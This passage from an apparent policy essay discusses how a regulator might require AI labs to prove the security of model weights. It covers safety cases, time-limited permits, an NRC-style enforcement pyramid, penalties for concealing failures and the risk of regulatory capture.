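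Cost is a serious argument against a legal requirement. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security for its research systems caused significant costs and delays, and that its monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covered. A large company can absorb these costs and delays more easily than a new competitor can. If only one country makes its labs wait, labs elsewhere also gain time to catch up, although a lab loses its lead at once if a rival state steals its model.

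The harder problem is that there is no agreed standard of proof. Feakins and colleagues call the debate over safety cases for the most capable models "nascent". A regulator that demanded proof of SL5, which may still be beyond every lab, might stop all training above its threshold. If it accepted SL3, a lab might cite its permit as evidence that it could keep out state attackers.

A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it did the work badly because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for so long must be safe anyway. A lab that has never discovered a theft could easily make the same mistake and assume its weights are secure.

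A more modest rule would require evidence that labs can produce now. Before training a model above the threshold, a lab would have to show that no ordinary account could copy the weights, that testers starting with an employee's account had failed to reach a dummy file in twelve weeks, and that its staff had noticed most attempts to send data out. The permit would expire after a year and would list the attackers it did not cover. The regulator would have to answer within 30 days and explain any refusal. The rule would keep the least protected labs from training the most valuable models, though it would not prove that a state couldn't steal a model from a lab with a permit.

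### Objections to gradual escalation

Baldwin and Black doubted that step-by-step escalation suits potentially catastrophic risks, and the loss of a powerful model may well be one. In the illustrative pyramid, a stubborn lab could leave a gap open for 58 days: 30 after its warning, 14 after its fine and 14 under restriction. If the chance of theft is 20 per cent a year, spread evenly, the chance of losing the weights in that time is about 3.5 per cent, compared with about 0.06 per cent if the lab blocks the route through the gap within a day.

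This is why the 24-hour rule has to be separate from the penalties. The regulator can take its time deciding who deserves a fine, but the route has to be closed quickly. A lab that leaves a proven route open after the 24 hours should go straight to suspension, which also disconnects the weights. If a spy copied the weights before anyone found the gap, neither these measures nor escalating faster would help.

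Another worry is that labs will hide their failures if failures lead to punishment. FirstEnergy's employees misled the NRC when the alternative was an early shutdown, which would have been expensive. The pyramid reduces the temptation by charging nothing for a first failed test, and leniency for labs that report their own gaps reduces it further. But even an honest lab has to pay for repairs and put up with extra inspections. If these cost $50 million and the regulator discovers a quarter of concealed failures, the penalty for concealment has to exceed

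$50 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million

If an independent referee receives the testers' records during the test, the regulator might discover 80 per cent of concealed failures, and a penalty of about $63 million would be enough. Some labs would still find less obvious ways to avoid bad results, such as pressing for easy tests, so the regulator should choose the testers and the targets.

Discretion also lets an inspector favour a lab she likes, or one that might hire her next year. With so few labs, she will get to know the same security managers well. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at negotiations and the right to take firms to court. Weight security is too secret for most of this, but a legislative committee or a second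 agency with cleared staff could provide some of this oversight.

The NRC decides most of its responses in advance. Each column of the action matrix has an expected response, and the manual has a procedure for deviating from it. Outsiders can also follow the results. *Reactor Performance* (2024), compiled for the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, tracks which column each reactor was in from late 2000 to the end of 2023. An AI regulator could likewise publish each lab's rung and any decision to be more lenient or harsher than its own table requires.

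Fixed rules also have a drawback, because a lab can aim to stay just below each trigger. The regulator therefore needs some freedom to move a lab up the pyramid when several small findings together amount to a serious problem, as they did at Davis-Besse. It seems better to let inspectors add scrutiny on their own judgement but require a senior official to sign and publish reasons for any leniency.

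Inspectors may not follow even a well-designed pyramid. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, observes that gradual escalation has "proved challenging in many respects". He suggests that the pyramid appealed to practitioners because it gave theoretical backing to the professional autonomy they wanted. An agency could therefore praise the pyramid while its inspectors went on deciding cases as they always had.

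The nuclear record gives some grounds for optimism. By 2006 the NRC had put more than three-quarters of the 103 operating reactors under extra oversight at some point, so plants did move between columns. But the NRC had resident inspectors at every plant, decades of data on equipment failures and an undisputed power to shut a reactor down. An AI regulator might start with none of these. It could at least check whether its staff were following the pyramid by recording every trigger and every response, then asking an outsider to count how often the response matched the trigger.

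Mascini also argues that the focus on the pyramid has drawn attention away from political questions that were central to Ayres and Braithwaite's book. For AI labs, somebody has to choose the capability above which a lab needs permission, and how many strong labs a regulator may wrongly fault to catch a weak one. Inspectors can report the downsides of each choice, but a legislature should make it.
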